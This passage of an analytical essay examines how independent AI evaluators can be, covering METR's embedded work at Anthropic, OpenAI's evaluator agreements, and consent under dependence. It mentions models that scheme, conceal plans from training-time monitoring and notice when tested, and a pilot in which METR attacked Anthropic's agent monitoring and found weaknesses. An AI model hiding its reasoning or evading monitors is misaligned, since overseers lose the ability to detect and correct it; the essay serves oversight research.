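The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories. The letter calls for evaluators that AI companies do not own or govern and that have no other significant business with those companies. It also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can still count on after an unflattering conclusion. Much of this is structural, so even people who judge evaluations one at a time seem to want some protection in place before the work starts.

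### METR's report on Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is a good test of the approach. METR worked with the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed staff. In November it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

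METR depended on Anthropic for nearly all of its evidence, so its formal position was weak and its conduct deserves a closer look. Some of that conduct is reassuring. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. The prosecutor in *Ergi*, by contrast, had treated the gendarmes' report as strong evidence.

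ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as writing that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions. McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic "redacted a lot" because the material was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Infobae reports that the redactions removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

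Those redactions are a bigger problem for this view than the job talks. Judges can excuse a weak formal position because they can read what the investigators did, but readers of METR's report could read only part of it. Readers of many other evaluations learn even less. *Audit Cards* (2025) analysed existing AI evaluation reports and found that most omitted the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access.

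It is also hard to say how unwelcome METR's findings were. Anthropic presumably didn't like hearing that its public risk report had understated something, but McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors may well have been pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's report is evidence that it can contradict Anthropic in public, though the company may not have had much to lose in this case.

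### Objections to judging by conduct

A more general weakness of judging by conduct is that a reviewer can have a spotless record without ever having faced a hard case, so nobody knows what it would do under real pressure. People who judge by conduct can reply that they look at how a reviewer works, not at how many adverse findings it makes. The investigation into Cihan Tunç's death ended without a prosecution, and the Grand Chamber still found it independent enough because of how the prosecutor and the tribunal had worked. A reviewer that collects its own evidence and follows up awkward leads in an easy case has usefully shown diligence, but that diligence may not survive a threat to cut off its access. Planting a known fault to see whether the reviewer reports it would test its ability to find problems more than its willingness to report them under pressure.

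Conduct tests also come late. The Grand Chamber ruled on the Amsterdam shooting almost nine years after it happened, and on Tunç's death after eleven. By then an AI model would be long obsolete and would have done whatever harm it was going to do. Accountants avoid some of this delay by assessing threats before they accept a client, and AI evaluators could write AEF-1's conditions into their contracts. But at that stage there is no conduct to judge, so everyone is relying on promises and formal powers, much as supporters of structural rules would. The main difference is that the terms can vary from one review to the next.

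The reviewed party may object that it cannot know in advance what will count as independence. Two panels of the same court considered the same military tribunal and reached opposite conclusions, so Turkey could hardly have predicted the outcome. A rule against serving officers on such tribunals would have been much clearer. A company that spends months opening its systems to an evaluator has a fair interest in knowing beforehand whether anyone will accept the evaluation.

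Clear questions have their own drawback, as the job talks at Anthropic show. The accountants compromise by banning ties that are easy to define, such as shareholdings, and assessing the rest case by case. Other remedies stop short of exclusion. Bak-Coleman cites American heart associations whose guideline panels let a member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let a recent employee of the developer explain how its systems work but leave the conclusions to others.

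## The view that dependence is worth accepting for access and expertise

Outsiders often cannot work out how a developer's systems operate, so a former employee can be useful on a review. For this reason, people who hold the third view accept that a reviewer working inside a company needs its permission, its equipment and some of its goodwill. They think the knowledge is worth this dependence, because a reviewer who stays outside the company may find nothing, even when free from pressure.

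Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested AI models remotely, by sending them questions. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators learn little this way about risks from how a company uses and guards its models internally. Remote evaluators cannot tell whether the company monitors all its AI agents or whether anyone acts on the alarms. A company could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but they would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, which engineers keep changing.

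Some evidence also disappears before release. The rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. Charnock and colleagues also discuss scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming can become more common during training and then vanish, because the model has learned to make its plans sound innocent or not to write them down. An evaluator who sees only the finished model could miss this evidence.

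Developers also have their own reason to give reviewers access. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It said it would instead show the material to evaluators, who would report their conclusions to the public.

Close access can make a reviewer less dependent in one respect. The prosecutor in the *Ergi* case worked outside the gendarmerie but relied heavily on its report. An evaluator who can search a company's logs and ask the engineer who built a monitor about an odd result needs the company's summary less. The evaluator relies more on the company for premises and permission but less for technical interpretation. Whether that is a good exchange depends largely on how easily the company can revoke that permission.

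### How embedded assessments work

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers in *alignment*, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. They identify seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before starting.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation of Charnock and colleagues |
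|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Internal systems; staff; documents | All three, with reasons from the company whenever it refuses a request |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish agreed work; continuously | Continuously |
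| When do they come? | When the company chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | Continuous presence, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a statement that the review happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
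| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually government in the gravest cases |

The timing of visits affects how much a favourable report is worth. A company that decides when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results. If visits follow a fixed schedule, staff have time to tidy up beforehand. Unannounced visits avoid this, but they are hard to arrange when evaluators need vetting and company laptops. Keeping evaluators on site continuously deals with most of these problems and lets them start quickly after an incident.

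Being on site also changes what employees tell evaluators. Charnock and colleagues think employees may informally mention worries they have never raised with management. Employees may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. Checking what staff say against the systems and documents helps, since information missing from one source may show up in another.

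Several of the proposed terms are meant to protect the evaluators' judgement. Agreeing on access in advance makes it harder for the company to narrow that access once the evaluators find something worrying. The evaluators keep editorial control of their report. The company can correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but it cannot remove a finding for being unfavourable. The evaluators state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. The company also promises not to sue them for testing within the agreed scope.

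Other terms deal with careers and friendships. Evaluators might have to wait before taking a job at a developer they have assessed. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Evaluators might also rotate between reviews, so that nobody spends years with the same people. But a newcomer has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and a small organisation may have nobody else to send. In that case, Charnock and colleagues suggest having the evaluator's colleagues outside the company check the findings periodically.

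Some developers might agree to host evaluators only if an exit clause let them block publication and disclose only the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a clause could persuade more companies to take part, but they still want a guarantee that developers cannot block findings. That seems right, because a company would have the most reason to use the clause when the findings were worst.

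### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In a March 2026 pilot, METR employee David Rein attacked part of Anthropic's agent monitoring. The pilot gives some idea of what a reviewer working closely with a company can find. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer questions.

Rein found several weaknesses that were new to Anthropic. The company has since fixed some of them, one in less than a day. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The exercise also produced test material that METR expected would help Anthropic improve its monitoring.

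Charnock and colleagues cite the pilot as evidence that evaluators need to be inside the company, and quote METR's description of a weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Rein's fuller assessment was that many of the weaknesses were easy to guess, though many others were not. An outsider might therefore have suspected some of them, but a suspicion is not much use to a company or the public until someone tests it, and testing these required access to the live systems.

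The pilot provides less evidence about independence. Companies usually want to hear about security holes, particularly when they are reported privately, so Rein's findings were not very unwelcome. Telling Anthropic that it should stop using a model internally would have been much harder. METR's public account also doesn't mention an agreed procedure in case Anthropic declined to fix something.

Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and a redacted version went to some of METR's staff. METR published more detailed findings in May as part of its *Frontier Risk Report*. An evaluator's colleagues can be a good check on someone who has grown too close to a company, but in this case they could not read the whole report.

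### What developers wanted and what they promised

A year before the companies began promising employee-like access, they made a more cautious case for outside review. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of the leading AI developers that belong to the Forum, describes outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement for it. Internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring different methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh look at the evidence.

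The Forum distinguishes three roles for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's own work, for instance by repeating a test in which a model scored just below a danger threshold. They can test the same claim with their own methods. Or they can supply skills and staff that the developer lacks, perhaps in a specialised or classified field.

This is a sensible account of how outsiders can improve a company's safety work. It is less helpful to someone who doubts the company, because the company decides when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that fully repeating a test may be infeasible if it would reveal commercially sensitive information, so outsiders might be unable to repeat the most important test.

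In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went well beyond this. He wanted every leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the processes used to train them. He said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that such evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

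OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on X that having independent evaluators with employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

By early December, Anthropic had done much of what it promised. Reuters reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR had also published a heavily redacted assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI development was accelerating. But only METR had this level of access, and the arrangement was less than two months old, so it was too early to know how long the "ongoing" access would last.

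OpenAI had done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fell well short of Altman's pledge:

- Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could work against the company covertly and whether its safeguards would notice. It will publish two reports.
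- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. METR had proposed a much broader survey. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on agreeing a scope.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to judge alignment, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a longer follow-up in early 2027.
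- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first task on Amodei's list. Each agreement covers a chosen problem for a limited time, much as the Frontier Model Forum had described in 2025. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them far more. The agreements are pilots, and OpenAI may extend them, but as of early December it had not yet provided what Altman promised.

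### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

Other industries have had reviewers on site for much longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, stations at least two *resident inspectors* at each plant. They work there day to day, so they can see how the plant runs outside special inspections. Federal regulations require the owner to give them the same unfettered access as regular plant employees.

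Inspectors who see the same people every day may come to like them, or to accept their explanations too readily. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power as a precedent for rotating inspectors, which limits the time any inspector has to become comfortable at one plant. They also point to conduct rules for other reviewers who work closely with companies. US audit firms, for example, must describe in writing every relationship that might reasonably seem to affect their independence, before they take on a client and each year afterwards.

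The nuclear example supports daily contact between reviewers and companies, but it gives little support to relying on a company's permission for access. Resident inspectors work for the Commission, and an owner who dislikes their reports cannot remove them. The rule is stricter for American slaughterhouses, which may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. A slaughterhouse that shut out its inspector would have to stop work, whereas an AI company that ended METR's access could keep training models.

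Amodei seems to see the value of a legal requirement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on the most capable AI. If a law gave evaluators a right to enter and someone other than the company chose them, they could gain the knowledge that comes from working inside the company without depending on the company for it. Most people who want independence built into law would presumably welcome that. The disagreement is mainly about what to do before such a law exists, when the choice may be between access on a company's terms and very little access.

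### Whether evaluators soften reports to keep their access

A company that can withdraw access gives its evaluators a reason to write mild reports. Charnock and colleagues recognise this risk for evaluators who hope for future work and for those who grow close to the company's staff, but it can affect even an evaluator who cares only about safety.

Suppose an evaluator expects to find ten serious faults in another year inside a company, but thinks a paragraph it is about to publish has a one-in-ten chance of ending the arrangement. On average, publishing would leave one serious fault undiscovered. Unless the paragraph is worth more to the public than finding that fault, the evaluator has a respectable reason to leave it out, and readers would never know it had. This reason gets stronger as the access gets more valuable, so the best argument for working closely with a company is also an argument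 for not upsetting it.

Defenders of embedded assessments can reply that expelling a critic would damage a company's reputation. Amodei argues that companies compete for staff partly on their safety practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. A developer that had boasted about its evaluators would find it awkward to expel them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good cultural fit. Concern for reputation protects evaluators only if outsiders learn why the relationship ended, and a company can quietly let a contract expire.

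METR's experience offers some support for this view, because METR kept its place as an evaluator after at least one pointed public criticism. In May 2026, it criticised Anthropic's risk report, saying among other things that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any evaluator had received before.

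But METR is unusually well known, and dropping it would have attracted attention. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. A less prominent evaluator might have had to accept the original terms, and SecureBio still needs permission to publish.

Publication can discourage a company from hiding things. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions. These rights help an evaluator who is willing to use them, but they do not help readers learn what an evaluator chose to omit.

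Defenders can also argue that when several teams assess a company, any team that leaves out a serious problem risks another team reporting it. At OpenAI, though, the four organisations have largely different tasks, so none is well placed to notice what another has omitted. Competition could even weaken oversight if a company can replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies. At least two teams would need to examine the same systems and publish separately to check each other's work, which would require more of the very few qualified people.

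## The view that approval counts only when refusal is affordable

More evaluators would give an authority better evidence, but the authority would still have to decide what to do with it. People who hold the fourth view would give the officials' approval in the renewal case little weight if the officials could not accept the consequences of refusing. This would be true even if the officials had secure legal protection, a good record and excellent access.

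Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem, which is whether people have really agreed to something if saying no would have been disastrous.

### Consent without a way out

Some eighteenth-century political thinkers held that people owe their government obedience because they have agreed to it, if only by continuing to live in the country. Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that a poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the artisan to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who stays on board because he would drown if he left. Staying does not show that the man freely accepts the captain's rule. Hume allowed that people can consent silently, but only where they think the matter depends on their choice. A foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws comes closest to giving this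 kind of consent.

Hume also imagined a usurper who keeps such strict order for ten or twelve years that nobody rebels or even complains. The people still hate the usurper and obey because they must, so their silence is not consent. By the same reasoning, if officials renewed an AI system's licence ten times without objection, that would not show they were content with the system.

Later philosophers tried to say when pressure spoils a choice. According to Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, the usual starting point is Robert Nozick's 1969 article on the subject. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, so identifying one requires a *baseline*, the situation to compare the proposal with. Nozick described a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared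 with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick thought the right baseline was the one the slave would prefer, which is the moral one, so the proposal is a threat.

On Alan Wertheimer's theory, a person is coerced only if the proposal made to them is wrongful and they are morally entitled to give in. Someone may perhaps damage a car to avoid losing an arm, but may not kill a stranger to stop an enemy from trampling their flowers. On this theory, officials who licensed a dangerous system to spare themselves some inconvenience could not plead coercion, even if the company had threatened them.

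In the renewal case, though, refusal would leave the oversight body worse off even if the company made no threats and did nothing else wrong. Theories of coercion therefore don't cover many such cases, and accounts based on the chooser's options fit them better.

Joseph Raz gave one such account. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for an autonomous life as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Because options and independence are separate conditions, a person whom nobody controls or manipulates can still lack adequate options if only one course is bearable. A reviewer could be in that position even if it were free of domination in Pettit's sense.

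*The free market, force and choice* (Olsaretti, 2009) distinguishes being free from choosing voluntarily. Two of Olsaretti's examples, retold in *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008), show the difference. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave because nobody would stop her, but she does not stay voluntarily, because she stays only to avoid dying on the journey. Wendy lives in a city with an impassable fence around it, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there. For Olsaretti, a choice is non-voluntary when someone makes it because no alternative is acceptable by an objective standard such as well-being.

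An authority that was in no position to refuse might still resemble Wendy, if its officials renewed the system because they found it safe. But outsiders can't tell the officials' reasons from the renewal alone. Under the fourth view, approval therefore counts only if the authority was in a position to refuse, which outsiders can investigate more easily.

Whether approval is voluntary also depends on what the officials believe. Colburn describes a bank manager who opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could have refused, but she still acted non-voluntarily. Officials who wrongly think that no other system could protect their networks are in the same position. They may have a *fallback*, a working substitute for the system, without knowing that it works. A trial run would show them that it does, which would give them a real choice about whether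 to approve the system.

### Working out when to refuse

Simple arithmetic shows how dependence changes a decision. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that a system is unsafe, and let *L* be the harm an unsafe system would do. Refusing prevents that harm but brings the refusal cost, *R*. Approving has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so a reviewer who wants the smallest expected loss refuses when *p* × *L* is greater than *R*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than the refusal threshold, *R*/*L*.

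The refusal cost has two parts. *S* is the ordinary benefit that people give up by going without something useful. *D*, the dependence cost, exists only because the reviewer or the public has come to rely on the system. In the renewal case, *S* includes the time that quick log summaries save. *D* includes the damage from intruders whom the authority can no longer keep out because it dismissed its own security staff after the system arrived.

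Suppose *L* is 1,000 and *S* is 50, in whatever unit the reviewer uses for harm. The system stays the same while reliance on it grows. Before testing the system, the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance it is unsafe (odds of 1 to 19).

| Dependence cost (*D*) | Refusal cost (*R* = *S* + *D*) | Refusal threshold (*R*/*L*) | How much a test must multiply the odds of danger to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
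| 0 | 50 | 5% | 1 (already there) |
| 150 | 200 | 20% | 4.75 |
| 350 | 400 | 40% | About 12.7 |

Suppose the worst possible test result multiplies the odds of danger by 10. The odds then rise from 1:19 to 10:19, so the reviewer puts the chance that the system is unsafe at about 34%. The reviewer refuses if the threshold is 5% or 20%. If the threshold is 40%, the reviewer approves whatever the test result. Once *D* passes about 295, the test can no longer change the decision.

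In this example, the test cannot change what the officials do, even if they run it carefully, believe its result and publish it in full. This happens without any bias, secrecy or pressure from the company. Testing could affect their decision again if they reduced their dependence or found a better test. If the worst result multiplied the odds by 20, it would raise the probability to about 51%, enough for refusal even at the 40% threshold.

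The calculation leaves out the extra weight a reviewer may reasonably give to a catastrophe, which lowers the threshold. It also leaves out options other than approving or refusing outright, such as renewing for three months, forbidding the riskiest uses, or announcing that the licence will end in a year. Notice is particularly useful because *D* depends on time. An authority that would be defenceless tomorrow without the system might be able to hire staff and buy a substitute within a year, so an official who says that refusal is impossible should also say how much notice would make it possible.

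The threshold also depends on the size of the possible harm. If *L* were 100,000 instead of 1,000, even a refusal cost of 400 would give a threshold of only 0.4%. With a harm that large, a reviewer could not easily use dependence as a reason to approve. But the refusal cost may be enormous too, for example if hospitals or power stations could not run without the system.

### Prudence, evidence and authority

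When an oversight body had a lot to lose by refusing, defenders of its approval often mean that approving was sensible, and critics often mean that the approval proved nothing. Both can be right, because an approval can support three different claims.

An approval is *prudent* if it was the best decision available at the time. In the example, a 34% chance of danger makes the expected harm from renewing about 345, which is less than the loss of 400 from refusing. Renewing on those numbers is therefore prudent, although it may have been imprudent to let the dependence grow earlier.

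A reviewer's approval is evidence of safety only if the reviewer is less likely to approve an unsafe system than a safe one. Suppose a test gives a bad result for 80% of unsafe systems and 8% of safe ones. The reviewer and an outsider both start with a 5% estimate that the system is unsafe, and the outsider learns only that the reviewer approved it. If the reviewer refuses after bad results, the outsider can infer that the system passed, and the chance that it is unsafe falls to about 1.1%. If the reviewer approves whatever the result, the outsider learns nothing from the approval and should stay at 5%.

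When the test has only two possible results, the approval is as informative at a threshold of 20% as at 5%, because the reviewer refuses after a bad result in both cases. Once the threshold passes 34%, the approval loses all its value. Growing dependence may therefore do little damage to a review for years and then a great deal. The decline would usually be more gradual for a test with many possible results, because the reviewer would first overlook mild warnings and only later serious ones.

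The test results can still be informative. An outsider who reads that the system failed should raise the estimate to 34%, whatever the officials decided. This supports the proposal by Kalkar and colleagues to keep findings separate from decisions. It also means a reviewer who can never risk refusing approval may still help by reporting faults that the company can fix.

The third claim is that the approval confers *authority*: the company may tell the people exposed to the risk that someone accepted it on their behalf. On the fourth view, the approval does not confer this authority if the approver had no acceptable alternative. A licence may then be legally valid without showing that anyone agreed to the risk in a way that should satisfy the public.

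Hume's essay partly supports this claim but also complicates it. Hume argued that most governments do not rest on consent, but he did not conclude that people may ignore them. He thought consent was the best foundation for government but seldom existed, so government needed another foundation as well. A defender of the renewal could similarly argue that the public needs the system, and that this need is enough to justify running it.

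That may be true, but it is a different justification. If a system is kept because it is needed, the case for keeping it weakens as soon as a good substitute exists, and the authority ought to be looking for one. Officials would also inform the public better by saying "we are renewing this because stopping would do more harm" than by saying "we have reviewed this and approved it".

### Costs to the public and costs to the reviewer

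Calling a decision "prudent" leaves unclear who would suffer from a refusal. Officials should consider the harm to patients if a hospital's computers stop working, but they should not expose other people to danger to avoid embarrassment or keep a minister's favour.

Suppose that *D* is 350, but only 50 of it falls on the public. The other 300 is budget and standing that the authority would lose without making anyone else worse off. A refusal also forgoes the ordinary benefit of 50, so the public loses 100 in total and its threshold is 10%. Officials who also count the authority's own losses use a threshold of 40%. After the worst test result, the chance of danger is 34%, so these officials approve, even though the public would be much better off if they refused.

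Lawmakers can deal with this case by giving the decision to a body that does not use the system, as advocates of structural independence would recommend. That does not help when the whole 350 falls on the public, because a new body with its own staff, money and computers would face the same 40% threshold and, if it cared about the public, would make the same decision. Only a fallback, a longer notice period or a better test would change the outcome.

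In practice the two kinds of loss overlap. An authority that loses its network protection may also lose citizens' private records, and a government institute that loses its mandate may leave nobody to test the next model. Officials can easily describe their own losses as the public's, and often half believe it. This would be harder if they had to list each possible loss, and who would suffer it, before seeing the test results.

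Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about what makes a choice non-voluntary. Colburn thinks that only the prospect of serious harm to the chooser, or to people whose well-being the chooser treats as their own, does so. A strong swimmer who jumps into a pond to save a drowning baby has no morally acceptable alternative, but it would be odd to call the rescue non-voluntary. On this account, officials who renew a system to protect strangers in hospital are choosing voluntarily, whereas officials who fear for their own organisation's survival may not be. Olsaretti was unconvinced and wanted the moral character of the options to count too, according to an excerpt in the Diversity Reading List, an online guide to philosophical texts.

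The answer affects how much anyone should blame the officials, since Olsaretti holds that people are responsible for the consequences of a choice only if they made it voluntarily. It doesn't affect what an outsider can infer from an approval, because officials who would always approve provide equally little evidence of safety whether they do so for the patients' sake or their own.

### The patient who needs surgery

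Surgery is an obvious counterexample to this view. A patient who will die without an operation signs a consent form, and nearly everyone thinks the consent is valid. If consent counted only when patients could refuse without grave harm, surgeons could never get valid consent from the patients who most need surgery.

Supporters of the fourth view can reply that it matters who created the bad consequences of refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Thomas Aquinas treated coercion as a kind of necessity that one agent imposes on another. Kiener reports that almost all theorists still think coercion requires a person or group and not just bad circumstances. The patient's disease is a circumstance, but if the surgeon had poisoned the patient and then offered the only cure, nobody would treat the signature as valid consent.

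This reply is harder to make on Olsaretti's account, which considers the chooser's alternatives and not who produced them. In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a critical review of Olsaretti's book, de Jasay objects that this account allows people to be victims of forcing without anyone having forced them. Olsaretti sees the same defect in a man's choice to hand over his money at gunpoint and a worker's choice to take any wage to avoid unemployment. The dying patient's choice seems to share that defect. One possible answer is that a choice can be non-voluntary in Olsaretti's sense and still count as valid consent. Kiener notes that some philosophers think coercion means different things depending on whether the question is about wrongful interference, blame or consent.

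Some cases fall between the disease and the poisoner. David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive if the person making it actively keeps the other from something better, for example by offering a badly paid job while stopping the worker from looking elsewhere. Joel Feinberg went further, with an example in which a millionaire offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother has sex with him. Feinberg considered the offer coercive because it leaves her no acceptable alternative, even though the millionaire did not cause the illness or her poverty.

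*The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (2024) quotes an example from Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*. Milo Minderbinder raises the price of food in his mess halls until the soldiers have to hand over all their pay to eat. He says that he detests coercion and that they are free to starve instead. The essay argues that trade is voluntary only if people have an acceptable way to avoid it, and that in a modern economy a guaranteed basic income is the best way to provide one. A tested fallback would similarly give a reviewer an acceptable way to refuse, and outsiders would not have to work out how much pressure lay behind each approval.

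AI companies could be anywhere on this range. One company might sell a good product to an authority that then carelessly dismisses its security staff. Another might offer a discount on condition that the authority closes its old system, store the logs in a format no competitor can read, and hire the last people who know how to do the work by hand. The second company has deliberately made the authority dependent, then asks for its approval when it can no longer refuse. The approval this company receives deserves less respect than the approval the first receives, much as the employer in Zimmerman's example deserves less credit for the worker's agreement.

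The distinction is hard to apply because customers ask for some of the things that make leaving more expensive, such as low prices, free training and close integration with their other software. Proving that a company meant to trap its customers would also be difficult. It is more practical to ask whether the company chose to make leaving easier or harder, for example whether it let customers export their data or helped them test a substitute.

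Even a perfect account of who made refusal so harmful would answer only the question about authority. A dying patient's signature is not evidence that the operation is safe, whether the patient is dying from disease or poisoning. Patients learn about safety from others, such as the bodies that license surgeons and the researchers who count failed operations, and a reviewer has the same task. If it approves because it has no choice, everyone relying on it loses that information, even if no one is to blame for its dependence.

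The patient also takes the risk personally, whereas officials who license an AI system mostly accept risks for others. Surgery shows that a choice can be valid even when refusal would be terrible, which is a good objection to the claim that approval given under those conditions can never confer authority. But such approval may still be poor evidence of safety, and that claim is the stronger part of the fourth view.

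### Reliance that grows over time

The examples so far treat the difficulty of refusing something one depends on as fixed, but some writers think AI will keep increasing it across whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any AI system seizing power. Governments have had to consider citizens' interests to some extent because they need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in armies and offices. If AI does most of this, governments will need citizens less and AI more. The paper compares them to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their taxpayers.

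Several steps in the argument concern the ability to refuse. Firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, so a human fallback may start to disappear before the AI system is ready. As more of cultural and social life runs through AI, people who avoid it are at a growing disadvantage. Officials might need AI systems to review the decisions of other AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues think that oversight boards might continue to exist formally but struggle to exercise real control. They also expect that the more value a restriction on AI sacrifices, the harder people will try to get round it.

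In terms of the refusal threshold, *S* and *D* both rise. The rise in *S* may be good, because it means the systems are doing more for people. Supporters of the fourth view worry about the rise in *D*. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for AI errors, says that people's ability to oversee and override a system "decays precisely when the system is good". Bauer does not measure this, but it is plausible, since officials have little reason to practise a job that a machine does well every day. If Bauer is right, a long record of success would give people more reason to trust a system but also make it harder to stop if it goes wrong.

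Two other papers apply similar reasoning to governments and organisations. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, lists ways governments could lose the option of restraining advanced AI. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI and public support for it as difficult to reverse, and AI companies' political influence as reversible. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for favouring such restraint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right and physical means to stop a system and still find stopping it very hard. According to the paper, this is not inevitable, because independent fallbacks, people who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for switching over all make stopping it easier.

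Critics doubt Kulveit and colleagues' view that reliance on AI leads to gradual disempowerment. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough notes, argues that the most convincing versions of the story depend on AI systems with bad goals or end with a few people holding most of the power. The notes add that handing decisions to well-aligned AI systems might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. They also suggest that society can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help.

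The first of these points is a good reply to the view that dependence is bad in itself. People depend on water companies and would not be better off digging wells. But the point depends on the systems being aligned, and a reviewer exists partly to find out whether they are. If a society has not checked this before it becomes unable to refuse the systems, its later approvals cannot provide the missing evidence.

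Waiting for the problem to appear has a similar weakness. In the worked example, the officials understand the problem better after the test, but by then the dependence cost has risen too far for them to act. Waiting works well only if knowledge grows faster than dependence, which could happen. AI might make it much cheaper to build and test substitutes, and a government that relies on AI in general need not rely on any one company's model. An authority that can switch to a rival's system within a week has a low dependence cost for each system, even if it could not manage without AI. Switching would help only if the rival's system were different enough not to share the same fault.

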